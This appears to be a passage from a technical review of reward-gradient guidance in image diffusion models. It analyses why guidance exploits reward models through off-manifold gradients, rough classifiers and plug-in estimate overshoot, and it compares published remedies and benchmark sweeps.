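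Zhang and colleagues also report a result that probably includes some reward hacking, though they don't regard it as such. When they made CLIPScore the target on Stable Diffusion 3, with the stabilizer on, it rose from 29.5 to 45.6, while HPSv2 and PickScore stayed within 0.05 of their starting values and ImageReward barely changed. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image matches its prompt, did rise, from 83.9 to 88.6.

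The pictures probably did match their prompts better, but by less than the target reward suggests. Drawing ten ordinary samples and keeping the one with the best CLIPScore raised VQAScore to 87.4, which is about three quarters of the gain in VQAScore for about a sixth of the rise in CLIPScore. Most of the remaining rise in CLIPScore was not clearly matched by an improvement in any other measure, although nobody rated these pictures by eye.

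### What went wrong in the pictures

Fourteen of these cases have a visible fault. This count excludes the archaeologist image, whose unguided version had similar faults, and the diner sign, whose score fell. A case with two faults appears in two rows.

| Visible fault | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong content | Indigo bird, welder, artist, miner's split scene, black duck, fly, white cat, blank pig and rabbit | 8 |
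| Extreme colour or brightness | Artist, fox, white cat, whitened black animal, oversaturated pictures under learned rewards | 5 |
| Noise or fine texture | Spoon | 1 |
| Other | Misshapen objects, unevenly brightened market | 2 |

Lost content is the most common fault, and fine adversarial texture is rare. In seven of the 14 cases, the reward was simple arithmetic on pixels or a file size and used no neural network, so these cases can't involve adversarial gradients in the narrow sense. Their scores could rise without the image improving because the reward left out most of what matters in a picture.

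Among the seven cases with a learned reward, only the spoon has the noisy look people tend to associate with adversarial images. The indigo bird and the misshapen objects may have the same cause, but their appearance doesn't prove it.

These numbers describe what researchers chose to publish, and a missing welder illustrates the problem better than a faint pattern does. Visual inspection is also likely to miss changes that are too small to see. Such changes would produce a result like the CLIPScore one, in which one network's score rose sharply and the others moved little.

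## Why a reward gradient points away from natural images

A reward gradient can lead away from natural images for two separate reasons. First, natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all pixel arrays, and training a reward model on them doesn't determine how the reward changes outside that region. Second, a network's output can change sharply in response to image changes too small for a person to notice. Taking the gradient through the denoised estimate x̂₀ removes much of the first problem, but an ordinary classifier remains just as sensitive to these small changes.

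### A slope that training never checks

Imagine images with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, in which x₂ is always zero. The data then lie on a line in a plane. Suppose people's ratings equal x₁, and a reward of the following form learns to predict them:

r(x) = x₁ + b·x₂

The term b·x₂ is zero on every training image, so rewards with b = 0 and b = 3 fit the ratings equally well.

The difference matters once guidance begins. With b = 3, the gradient is (1, 3), so a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves the image 0.1 along the line and 0.3 off it. The reward rises by 1.0, and 0.9 of that comes from leaving the line, where nobody has rated an image.

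Training does not push such a slope towards zero by default. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies small networks trained on data in a linear subspace, a flat region through the origin like the line above. Each hidden unit compares the input with a vector of weights. Gradient descent changes that vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace, so the part perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The paper proves that these perpendicular parts can add up to a large gradient perpendicular to the data, and that this gradient grows as the data occupy fewer dimensions. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) also notes how little such gradients move from their starting values. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training, would reduce the perpendicular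 parts.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) gives a broader argument that a classifier's gradients are arbitrary. A classifier produces one raw output, or logit, for each class. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes the logits' gradients but leaves the training loss and accuracy unchanged.

This argument doesn't apply to guidance, which uses the gradient of a log-probability. The classifier computes a log-probability by subtracting a normalizing term from the logit, and g(x) cancels because it appears in both. The freedom in the two-pixel example is real because the two rewards give different scores away from the line.

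### What the denoised estimate filters out

Now add noise to the two-pixel images, with a = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, and suppose that x₁ follows a standard normal distribution on clean images. The second pixel of a noisy image contains nothing but noise, so it has no effect on the average clean image:

x̂₀ = (0.8x₁, 0)

The Jacobian of this estimate has a single nonzero entry, 0.8. Multiplying the reward gradient (1, 3) by the Jacobian gives (0.8, 0). The component across the line is now zero for any value of b.

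The same thing happens more generally because the Jacobian is proportional to a covariance, a relation that Shen and colleagues use in their analysis:

∂x̂₀/∂xₜ = (aₜ/σₜ²)·Cov[x₀ | xₜ]

The covariance describes how the clean images that could have produced xₜ differ from one another. The Jacobian removes the part of the reward gradient that lies in directions where these images don't differ, and keeps most of the part that lies in directions where they differ a lot.

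Shen and colleagues steered a diffusion model that generates human motion as a sequence of body positions, using a loss that included the distance between the person's final position and a target. That distance depends only on the last frame, so its gradient with respect to the denoised estimate is zero for every earlier frame. MPGD without its autoencoder, which uses this gradient directly, could not steer the person accurately to the target. Guidance that uses the gradient with respect to xₜ also changes the earlier frames, because the denoiser has learned how the frames depend on one another.

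Training the reward on noisy images also removes the slope across the line. Noise spreads the two-pixel images over the whole plane while their ratings stay the same. Any nonzero b then adds b²σ² to the average squared error, so the best fit has b = 0.

Neither remedy ensures that the reward measures the right thing. A picture without the welder or the fly is still plausible, so a gradient towards it can pass through the Jacobian.

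### Guo and colleagues' two results

*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proves versions of both halves of the two-pixel example in higher dimensions. It assumes that the data lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space, with d much smaller than D. Every data point has the form x₀ = Au, where A is a D × d matrix with orthonormal columns and u follows a distribution with a density and a full-rank empirical covariance.

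Their Proposition 1 concerns "naive" guidance, which adds b(t)∇f(xₜ) to the score without going through the denoiser. The reward is f(x) = gᵀx, with g perpendicular to the subspace, so it equals zero on all the data and can rise only if a sample leaves them. If the strength b(t) stays above some b₀ > 0 after a certain time, then

E[x at time T − 1] = Cg, with C > e^(−5/2)·b₀ ≈ 0.08b₀

Time runs from 0 at pure noise to T at the finished image. On average, guidance moves the sample in a direction where there are no data points.

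However, this displacement is at T − 1, when the noise variance has fallen only from about 1 to 0.63 and the image is still far from clean. The published proof instead computes the displacement at T, and gets a nonzero answer by setting the noise variance to 1 − exp(−√t), where t is the time left. But the sampling equation in the same proof belongs to a different schedule, 1 − exp(−t). With that schedule and a constant strength b, a long run gives a displacement of about 1.5b·g at T − 1 but zero at T, because exact denoising removes the displacement by the end. The proposition therefore shows that naive guidance displaces a noisy intermediate image, but not that the finished image lies off the manifold.

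Theorem 1 concerns guidance through the denoised estimate, in the form

G(xₜ) = −β(t)·∇(y − gᵀE[x₀ | xₜ])²

where y is a target value for the reward, β(t) sets the strength and the gradient is with respect to xₜ. Guo and colleagues prove that G always lies in the data's subspace, for any vector g and any data distribution that meets their assumption. The proof has three steps.

1. Perpendicular to the subspace, xₜ contains only noise. The score in those directions is therefore −x⊥/σₜ², where x⊥ is the perpendicular part of xₜ.
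2. In Tweedie's formula this term cancels x⊥ exactly, so the denoised estimate depends only on the part of xₜ inside the subspace.
3. A change in xₜ perpendicular to the subspace therefore has no effect on the estimate, and the gradient has no perpendicular component.

The square in the formula changes the gradient's length and sign, but the gradient still lies along the same line. The argument also works for a nonlinear reward if g is replaced by the reward's gradient at x̂₀.

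Unlike Proposition 1, the theorem holds at every noise level. Its weak points are the assumptions that the subspace is flat and that the denoiser is exact.

Guo and colleagues relaxed the second assumption in a simulation. They trained a network with about 15 million parameters on 65,536 points from a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space. In unguided samples, the component outside the subspace was on average 3.9% as long as the component inside. They then chose a reward whose gradient had a component outside the subspace nine times as long as the component inside. Guidance through the denoiser kept samples much closer to the subspace than adding the gradient directly did, even though they had set larger reward increases per round for guidance through the denoiser.

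### Curved data and real images

Photographs lie on a curved manifold rather than in a flat subspace, so the average of several photographs usually lies off the manifold. The denoised estimate is such an average, so the Jacobian no longer completely removes the perpendicular component.

For example, suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the noisy point lies at distance aₜ from the centre. The Jacobian multiplies the outward part of a reward gradient by one factor and the part along the circle by another. The outward factor is 78% as large as the other at σ = 0.7, but only about 5% as large at σ = 0.3. Early in sampling, the data points compatible with the noisy point cover much of the circle, so they differ in both directions. Later they cover a short, nearly straight arc, so they differ mostly along the circle.

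Real data also have some spread around the manifold. If the two-pixel images varied across the line with a small standard deviation s, the Jacobian would remove almost all of the perpendicular component while σ was much larger than s, but only about half of it once σ had fallen to s.

*How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) avoids the problem with averages by using a flow map, a network that maps a noisy image directly to a finished sample. If every finished sample lies on a smooth manifold, a tiny change in the noisy image can only move the sample along that manifold. The flow map's Jacobian therefore removes the reward gradient's perpendicular component exactly, even when the manifold is curved. According to the paper, an exact manifold is an idealization, and for real images the perpendicular component should become small instead of zero.

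The Jacobians of trained networks seem to contain this geometric information. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses the Jacobian of a learned score to separate directions along the manifold from directions across it, accurately enough to correct guidance that had pushed samples off the manifold. The method still needs testing on more recent architectures.

Guo and colleagues also tested data without a flat subspace, using points drawn uniformly from a solid ball in 64 dimensions. For the same reward, guidance through the denoiser kept samples closer to the ball than naive guidance did. This is a limited test of curvature because a solid ball extends in all 64 dimensions instead of forming a thin surface. But about 96% of the ball's volume lies within 5% of the radius from its surface, so the data resemble a curved shell.

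Their test on images is less encouraging. They guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 through the denoised estimate, using a classifier whose final layer they had replaced with random weights, so a higher reward could not indicate a better picture. Over repeated rounds of guidance, the reward rose and the images changed from realistic photographs with detailed backgrounds to more abstract, stylized pictures. Evidently, a filtered gradient can still change an image a great deal when the reward is meaningless.

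The Jacobian may not be necessary either. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) describes a guidance method that never differentiates through the denoiser. It analyses guidance as projected gradient ascent, which takes a step along the gradient and then returns to the nearest allowed point. Denoising approximates this return. In this account, a step away from natural images does little harm if enough accurate denoising follows it.

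### Rough networks and averaging over noise

Even a gradient that stays on the manifold can be misleading if the network's output changes sharply between similar images. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest amount its output can change per unit of distance between inputs, so if the constant is small, a slight change to the image cannot change the output much.

Proposition 3.2 in Shen and colleagues' paper shows how noise removes roughness. Take a loss ℓ that always stays between −C and C but may jump anywhere in between. Average it over Gaussian noise around each image:

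ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + σε)]

The averaged loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most C·√(2/π)/σ, however rough ℓ is. Its gradient also changes by at most 2C/σ² per unit of distance.

The published proposition mistakenly gives this second bound as 2C/σ. The last integral in the proof equals 2C/σ². A change of scale confirms this, because halving a function's width doubles its slopes but quadruples the rate at which they change. At σ = 0.1, the bound on the gradient's rate of change is therefore 200C, not 20C. Averaging still smooths the loss, but as the noise disappears, the guarantee weakens faster than in the published formula.

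Shen and colleagues use the proposition to explain why classifiers trained on noisy images resist adversarial gradients better than ordinary ones. The proposition applies only loosely, because a noise-trained classifier is a new network rather than an average of an existing one, and its loss is unbounded since a log-probability can fall without limit.

Guidance through the denoised estimate applies the ordinary network to a single image, x̂₀, without this averaging, so any jump in the network's output near that image directly affects the gradient.

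### Four classifiers drawing birds

Shen and colleagues compared four classifiers, taking 1,000 gradient steps with each towards either "goldfinch" or "cock". The unrecognizable "goldfinch" texture came from one of the four, an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained to resist adversarial examples | Recognizable birds |
| Trained on noisy images | Recognizable birds, but less vivid |
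| Ordinary ResNet-50 | No recognizable bird |
| The same ResNet-50 with random augmentation | The bird's colour and shape began to appear |

Random augmentation averages over altered copies of the image. Shen and colleagues also used it with CLIP, with ten copies at each step. Averaging over copies with added noise would follow the proposition more directly, but an image has so many pixels that this would take an impractical number of copies. Augmentation takes little computation by comparison. With CLIP guiding the diffusion model, ten copies raised the time per step from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds.

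The two ResNet-50 rows are the most informative because they use the same network weights and differ only in the averaging. The noise-trained classifier differs from the ResNet-50 in other ways. It also received a noise level that fell over the steps, which may have helped fix the image's overall shape before its details.

The test doesn't separate roughness from geometry. With no denoiser to filter the gradients, the texture in the ResNet-50 results could come from sharp local changes, slopes that training never constrained, or both. The test also covers only two classes, and the researchers judged the results by eye.

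### What happens when the classifier is more robust

Kawar and colleagues tested the classifier's role more directly by changing its training and then using it for guidance. They kept Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional ImageNet diffusion model and classifier architecture, but trained the classifier on attacked images. At each training step they did the following:

1. Add noise to a photograph, as in ordinary training for classifier guidance.
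2. Change the noisy image in up to seven small steps that make the classifier less confident in the correct label, stopping as soon as it gets the label wrong.
3. Train the classifier to give the attacked image its correct label.

The attack could move an image by a distance of at most 0.5, a tiny change for a 128 by 128 pixel image. Early in training, many images needed little or no attack because the classifier already misclassified them.

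Without guidance, the diffusion model had an FID of 5.91. The ordinary noise-trained classifier reduced it to 2.97 and the robust classifier to 2.85. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.78 with the ordinary classifier to 0.82 with the robust one, while recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

People also tended to prefer the robust classifier's images. Kawar and colleagues made 200 pairs of images with the same class and random seed within each pair, and collected about 25 opinions on each pair. More people preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The margin was smaller among individual answers, at 40.4% to 32.4%, with no difference reported in the rest.

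These comparisons used a guidance scale of 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one, because each had its best FID there. Some raters may therefore have preferred stronger guidance, not better gradients. The researchers also measured precision and recall at equal scales:

| Guidance scale | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
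| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At equal guidance scales, the robust classifier did at least as well as the non-robust one on both measures, so its advantage does not come only from stronger guidance. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, it also had a slightly better FID at every scale tested. Its best FID was 7.58, compared with 7.62 for the non-robust classifier and 7.67 without guidance.

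This is causal evidence that the classifier's gradients affect image quality, because the diffusion model stayed the same. But the effect is small, since the ordinary classifier had already achieved 96% of the improvement in FID on ImageNet. That classifier had trained on noisy images, so the experiment measures only what adversarial training adds to noise training. Replacing a rough classifier such as an ordinary ResNet-50 could make a larger difference.

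### Flattening a reward without retraining it

A robust human-preference reward is harder to build. Kim and Sim argue that it would need a more expressive network and more labelled data than is practical. Their CVPR 2026 paper treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack on the reward model, with the image generator as the attacker. They found a negative correlation between sharpness and preference scores, which fits this view.

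They also intervened on sharpness, which gives stronger evidence. Their method replaces the reward of an image with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood around it:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ < ρ

To approximate this, the method moves the image a distance ρ against the reward gradient and uses the gradient at the new point. This makes narrow peaks in the reward attract the image much less, because the reward is low a short distance from them. The method also makes a similar small change to the diffusion model's weights.

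Kim and Sim applied the method to several kinds of fine-tuning, all with HPSv2 as the target reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning with AlignProp had raised HPSv2 from 23.57 to 24.93, while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, HPSv2 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53, and ImageReward rose from 0.032 to 0.528. Changing only the images, not the weights, produced most of these gains.

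Held-out rewards rose, as expected if flattening prevents hacking. But the target reward, HPSv2, also rose by seven points, and it should have risen less if flattening had only stopped the model from exploiting it. Flattening apparently also helped the optimization itself, which may explain some of the gain in PickScore and ImageReward.

With ReFL, another fine-tuning procedure, HPSv2 was already 34.95 without flattening. Flattening raised HPSv2 by less than a point and PickScore by only 0.17. Kim and Sim's human study had 17 raters, and they regard it only as supporting evidence.

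The experiments are on fine-tuning, but reward guidance follows the same kind of gradient, so the part of the method that changes the image could in principle work for guidance too.

### Why some gradients look meaningful to people

When a robust classifier's gradient changes an image, people can often recognize features of the target class in the changes. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Kawar and colleagues found that their robust classifier's gradients on real photographs highlighted the object more clearly than an ordinary classifier's and contained less of the noise typical of adversarial examples.

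In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) call a model off-manifold robust if its output changes less when an image moves off the data manifold than when it moves along it. They prove that the gradients of such a model lie approximately on the manifold. In the two-pixel example, this means b is small compared with the slope along the line.

Adversarial training plausibly has this effect because it penalizes steep slopes in every direction. The model needs some slope along the data to tell one class from another, but it can be flat in directions that lead away from the data without losing accuracy. Srinivas and Bordt found off-manifold robustness in models trained with adversarial attacks, added noise or a direct penalty on the size of the gradient.

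They also prove that a Bayes-optimal classifier, one that gives the true probability of every label, is off-manifold robust. For the noisy images in diffusion sampling, Tweedie's formula shows why such a classifier's gradient would look meaningful. Apply the formula once to all images and once to images with label y, then subtract:

∇log p(y | xₜ) = (aₜ/σₜ²)·(E[x₀ | xₜ, y] − E[x₀ | xₜ])

The gradient is the average of the clean images with label y that could have produced xₜ, minus the average of all the clean images that could have produced it. If the label is "goldfinch", adding this difference to the picture would make it more like a goldfinch. When the data lie in a linear subspace, as in the two-pixel line example, both averages lie in that subspace, so their difference does too.

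Srinivas and Bordt measured perceptual alignment by how closely a classifier's gradients matched those of a generative model, rather than by asking people. This measure correlated well with off-manifold robustness. But more robustness is not always better. They distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, and the level affects both the alignment of the gradients and the model's accuracy. A reward flattened too strongly would lose useful slopes. Kim and Sim saw a hint of this on Stable Diffusion 3, where increasing the neighbourhood size ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered all three of their scores.

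## Why strong guidance makes it worse

Raising the guidance scale λ raises the target reward, but past some point the images get worse. The usual explanation is that the reward tracks quality on ordinary images, but strong guidance moves samples to images it wasn't fitted on. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead attribute the problem to the sampler, proving that guidance with a plug-in estimate can push samples too hard even when the reward is simple and correct.

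### Leaving the range where the reward was fitted

Suppose x measures how saturated a picture's colours are and follows a standard normal distribution over the model's ordinary pictures. Suppose also that quality is x − x²/4, so people like more saturation up to x = 2 and dislike it beyond that. The best linear fit to quality on ordinary pictures is the reward x − 1/4. It fits well, with a correlation of 0.94, because 98% of ordinary pictures lie below x = 2.

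The reward tilt moves the mean of x to λ and leaves the spread unchanged. The averages are then as follows.

| λ | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 5.75 | −3.25 |

Quality peaks at λ = 2 and returns to its starting level at λ = 4, even though the reward has risen by four points. These figures assume perfect sampling from the reward-tilted distribution, so the loss in quality is due entirely to errors in the reward model. Testing the model on additional ordinary images would hardly reveal the problem, because few of them lie where the model fits poorly.

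### Overshooting with a correct reward

To illustrate the rival account, suppose the reward is correct but the sampler is imperfect. The data are single numbers x drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The reward is −(x − a)², which is correct because the user wants x close to a.

The tilted density is proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − λ(x − a)²)

The exponent is still quadratic, so the tilt is another Gaussian. Writing k = λσ², its mean and variance are

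mean = μ + (a − μ)·2k/(1 + 2k)

variance = σ²/(1 + 2k)

As λ grows, the mean approaches a but never passes it.

Now consider what the sampler does at one step. Let m be the denoised estimate and v the variance of the clean values that could have produced the noisy one. The exact guidance term is the gradient of log hₜ, where hₜ averages exp(λr) over those clean values. For a Gaussian this average has a closed form:

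log hₜ = −λ(m − a)²/(1 + 2λv) + constant

With one guess, the plug-in estimate replaces the average with the value at a single clean x. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, leaving λr. Averaged over possible guesses, the gradient of λr is the gradient of −λ(m − a)². On average, one guess therefore pushes in the right direction but is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λv. Dandapanthula and Boffi's analysis draws the guess at random from the possible clean values. Using the denoised estimate instead gives the same average push here, because the gradient of a quadratic is linear.

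The exact push is gentler because some of the possible clean values are already near a. These values dominate the average of exp(λr), so hₜ falls slowly as m moves away from a. Using a single guess leaves out this spread, so the error is largest early in sampling, when v is large, and vanishes at the end.

To see how the error builds up, let c be the correlation between the noisy value and the finished one in unguided sampling. It rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the end. Let D be the average displacement that guidance has caused so far, measured on the scale of the finished value. The denoised estimate is then μ + cD on average, v equals σ²(1 − c²), and the sampling equations reduce to

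one guess: dD/dc = 2k(a − μ − cD)

exact: dD/dc = 2k(a − μ − cD) / (1 + 2k(1 − c²))

The exact equation has the solution D = c(a − μ)·2k/(1 + 2k), a steady movement that ends at the mean of the tilt. With one guess, the displacement at the end is

D = (a − μ)·√(πk)·e^(−k)·erfi(√k)

where erfi(z) is (2/√π) times the integral of exp(s²) from 0 to z. Differences between samples shrink by a factor of e^(−k), so the variance shrinks by e^(−2k). The table gives the mean's movement as a fraction of the distance from μ to a, and the final variance as a fraction of σ².

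| k = λσ² | Movement, exact tilt | Movement, one guess | Variance, exact tilt | Variance, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.0003 |

With weak guidance, the two nearly agree. Above about k = 0.85, the one-guess mean lies beyond a, where the reward is highest. The overshoot peaks at about 28% near k = 2.25. Beyond a, both the reward and the density of the original data fall, so no choice of λ in the exact tilt would put the mean there.

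Guidance overshoots a because the push stops only when cD equals a − μ. If c is 0.7 then, the displacement D is already 1.43 times the distance from μ to a, but the denoised estimate includes only part of that displacement. As the remaining noise disappears, the estimate moves past a and guidance reverses, too late to undo all of the overshoot.

This overshooting counts as reward hacking in Dandapanthula and Boffi's sense. At k = 1, the one-guess sampler ends with a higher average reward than the exact tilt. But at k = 4, the overshoot lowers the average reward by more than the smaller variance raises it if a is more than about 1.9 standard deviations from μ, so strong guidance can reduce both fidelity and reward.

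### How far the Gaussian result extends

The overshoot depends on how much fresh noise the sampler adds. The formulas above assume enough to make the finished value independent of the starting noise. Many practical samplers add less, and Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this produces an error in the opposite direction. For example, if the starting noise and the finished value have a correlation of 0.5, their general formula gives a one-guess movement of 0.68 at k = 1, almost the same as the tilt's 0.67. The variance is still too small, at 0.22 instead of 0.33.

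They also analysed the flow-map method from *How to Guide Your Flow*, which evaluates the reward at the end of a deterministic path. For data with standard deviation s, the mean moves a fraction 1 − e^(−πλs) of the way to a, so it never overshoots. The variance shrinks to e^(−2πλs) of its original value, or about 0.2% when λ = s = 1. Loss of variety is therefore a more dependable prediction of the theory than overshoot.

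The bias also depends on the shape of the reward. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the logarithm, since the logarithm of an average over a few guesses is biased even when the average itself is unbiased. The paper also notes an exception, which is that the plug-in estimate has no bias for Gaussian data and the linear reward r(x) = x. *VaLoP* (2026) likewise treats guidance through the denoised estimate as exact for a linear reward and inexact in general. The saturation example uses a linear reward on Gaussian data, so a one-guess sampler would reproduce its table exactly, including the fall in quality.

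Over-pushing thus comes from a reward that curves downwards, as it does around a peak. If the reward is instead +(x − a)², which curves upwards, and 2λv is below 1, the same algebra gives an exact push that is 1/(1 − 2λv) times the one-guess push, so the one-guess push is too weak. A neural reward curves downwards in some places and upwards in others, so the one-guess push may be too strong in some places and too weak in others.

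Dandapanthula and Boffi tested one reward with two peaks, on two-dimensional data from a mixture of Gaussians. Samples made with one guess again crowded too closely around the peaks. They had no formula for the correct answer in this case, so they used 1,000 guesses per step to approximate it.

At high noise, the reward estimate can be uninformative as well as biased. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) examined one-step guesses from a diffusion model trained on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and found the resulting reward estimates "essentially random" at the higher noise levels. The Gaussian theory doesn't account for this because the average of a single Gaussian is always a typical value, while the average of several separate clusters may lie in none of them.

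### More guesses, or a smaller λ at first

Averaging over more guesses of the clean image can improve the guidance estimate. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan et al., 2026) trains a network that draws a possible clean image from a noisy one in a single step, so extra guesses take much less computation. The resulting estimates approach the exact guidance as the number of guesses M goes to infinity.

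For the Gaussian example, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the approach can be slow. Each sample made with M guesses can be paired with a sample made with one guess so that no pair is further apart than a constant times √(log M). Doubling the largest shift this allows with eight guesses would take 4,096 guesses. This is only an upper limit on how much extra guesses can help, and the constant grows with λ, so it doesn't show whether eight are enough in a given case. In their simulation with k = 1.5, eight guesses brought little improvement.

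Their own remedy changes λ instead. Since one guess pushes too hard by a factor of 1 + 2λv, dividing by that factor corrects it:

λₜ = λ/(1 + 2λσ²₁|ₜ)

Here σ²₁|ₜ is the variance v from above. They call this reward damping. At k = 4, λₜ starts at a ninth of λ and rises to the full value as the noise disappears. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the schedule recovers the exact tilt with no extra computation. A smaller constant λ can't do that. At k = 1, the constant that gives the right variance moves the mean 77% of the way to a instead of the correct 67%.

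Images have no single known variance, so σ has to be tuned. Most of the FLUX.1 tests used λ = 100 and σ = 0.1. With these values, λₜ starts at 33 and reaches only 37 four fifths of the way through sampling. Guidance was applied in just five steps near the noisy end, so damping did little more than cut λ to a third. The picture of the artist was also generated with constant guidance at λ = 30, which should have been almost as strong. The pictures are therefore weak evidence that the shape of the schedule matters, though they do support using weaker guidance.

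In the symmetric Gaussian case, the plug-in gradient has the right direction but the wrong length. The FLUX.1 tests rescale the gradients, which removes that difference in length, so they can't confirm the factor 1 + 2λv.

### Choosing between distant modes

A distribution of images usually has several separate clusters, or modes, such as pictures with a legible sign and pictures without one. A reward tilt should move probability from low-reward modes to high-reward ones, but plug-in guidance does this badly.

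Suppose that 99.9% of the clean images compatible with a noisy one belong to mode A and 0.1% to mode B, and that λr is 10 points higher in B. The factor exp(10) is about 22,000, so B contributes 96% of the average of exp(λr), and exact guidance steers towards B. A single guess almost always falls in A, where the reward gradient only points towards higher-reward images of the same kind. Even eight guesses have only a 0.8% chance of including one from B.

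Dandapanthula and Boffi prove an extreme version for data drawn from two equal Gaussians centred at −μ and μ, with a reward of −R for negative x and 0 otherwise. Under the exact tilt, a sample falls on the positive side with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which is 99.3% when λR = 5. The reward is flat on each side, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and plug-in guidance with any finite number of guesses leaves the probability at one half. Drawing n samples and keeping the best raises it to 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation with 1,000 groups of samples, the best of four was on the positive side 93.1% of the time, compared with the predicted 93.8%.

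Such a proof is easy when the reward has no usable gradient. With a smooth reward centred near one of the two modes, guidance did shift samples towards that side. But the problem remained in a second test, where the data was spread evenly over the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard, the reward was a smooth bump around one point, and λ was 10. The variance, summed over both coordinates, was 0.457 for the exact tilt, 1.930 for guidance with one guess, and 1.397 with eight guesses. Guidance gave higher variance because many samples stayed in squares far from the bump. The same estimate can make samples too similar within a mode and leave too many of them in the wrong modes.

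Results were similar on FLUX.1 with a reward for a legible diner sign. Keeping the best of 16 samples raised the average probability of "Yes" to 0.90 both with and without guidance, which suggests that the starting noise mattered more than the guidance.

Takakura and colleagues avoid the logarithm. They guide with the gradient of the average reward, which they can estimate without bias from a few guesses if the guesses come from the right distribution. On a mixture with modes at −3 and 3 and a step-shaped reward, their method reached the correct mode, whereas finite-sample guidance toward the tilted distribution sometimes failed. However, following this gradient doesn't produce the tilted distribution, and the samples had the wrong distribution until the researchers added a term that keeps the samples close to the original model.

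That added term also helps on images. Takakura and colleagues steered image models towards blueness and used ImageReward to check how well the pictures still matched the prompt. The added term improved the trade-off between blueness and prompt match but didn't remove it, evidently because the reward still measures only blueness after the estimate is corrected.

### Over-concentration is not adversarial texture

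A Gaussian gives every value some probability, so it has no manifold for samples to leave. A quadratic reward has one smooth peak and no directions in which a tiny change greatly alters the score. The theory can therefore explain samples that are too alike or go too far in the requested direction, but not a meaningless texture that a classifier labels "goldfinch".

It even suggests that the bias is weakest where such textures would arise. The excess push depends on λσ² separately in each direction. Along the data manifold, where images differ a lot, σ² is large and the excess can be large, but across the manifold σ² is tiny, so the factor 1 + 2λv is close to 1. This doesn't hold if the reward curves very sharply across the manifold, because curvature multiplies the variance in that factor. Adversarial rewards may well curve that sharply, but then the reward's roughness is part of the cause.

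The two faults can also reinforce each other. If a sampler overshoots along a property such as saturation, it needs a smaller λ than exact sampling does to reach the region where the reward is no longer accurate. A user who sees images deteriorate as λ rises can't tell from that alone which fault is responsible.

### Sweeps of the guidance scale

The most useful recent measurements come from two papers by overlapping teams at KAIST. In *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward. They used prompts from GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. They did not use CLIP similarity or HPS, another human-preference reward, for steering.

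| Method | ImageReward (target) | CLIP similarity | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.426 |
| Universal guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.355 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.267 | 0.438 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.478 |

Universal guidance, the method of Bansal and colleagues, raised the target reward but lowered every other metric. On SDXL the changes followed the same pattern but were much smaller. ImageReward rose from 0.722 to 0.749, and GenEval fell from 0.545 to 0.541.

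Kim, Shin and colleagues report that a large λ pushes universal guidance's samples off the data manifold and makes them look unnatural. They blame the plug-in estimate, and find that its error grows in proportion to λ. This agrees with the Gaussian example, where the one-guess push exceeds the exact one by a fraction 2λv.

The row for DATE shows that the plug-in estimate can't be enough to cause the damage on its own. DATE uses the same estimate and the gradient of the same reward, but it uses the gradient to adjust the prompt representation that the diffusion model receives. It reached a higher ImageReward than universal guidance and improved all three held-out measures. Adjusting the prompt representation may make it harder for the gradient to add details that only the reward network responds to.

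LiDAR, the researchers' own method, uses no reward gradient. It draws 50 rough images, scores them, and steers the sample towards the high-scoring ones and away from the others. Raising λ improved every measure they tracked but slightly reduced variety, and they settled on λ = 5,000. A value this large is harmless here because λ only sets the weights on a fixed set of images. Once nearly all the weight is on the highest-scoring image, raising λ further changes almost nothing.

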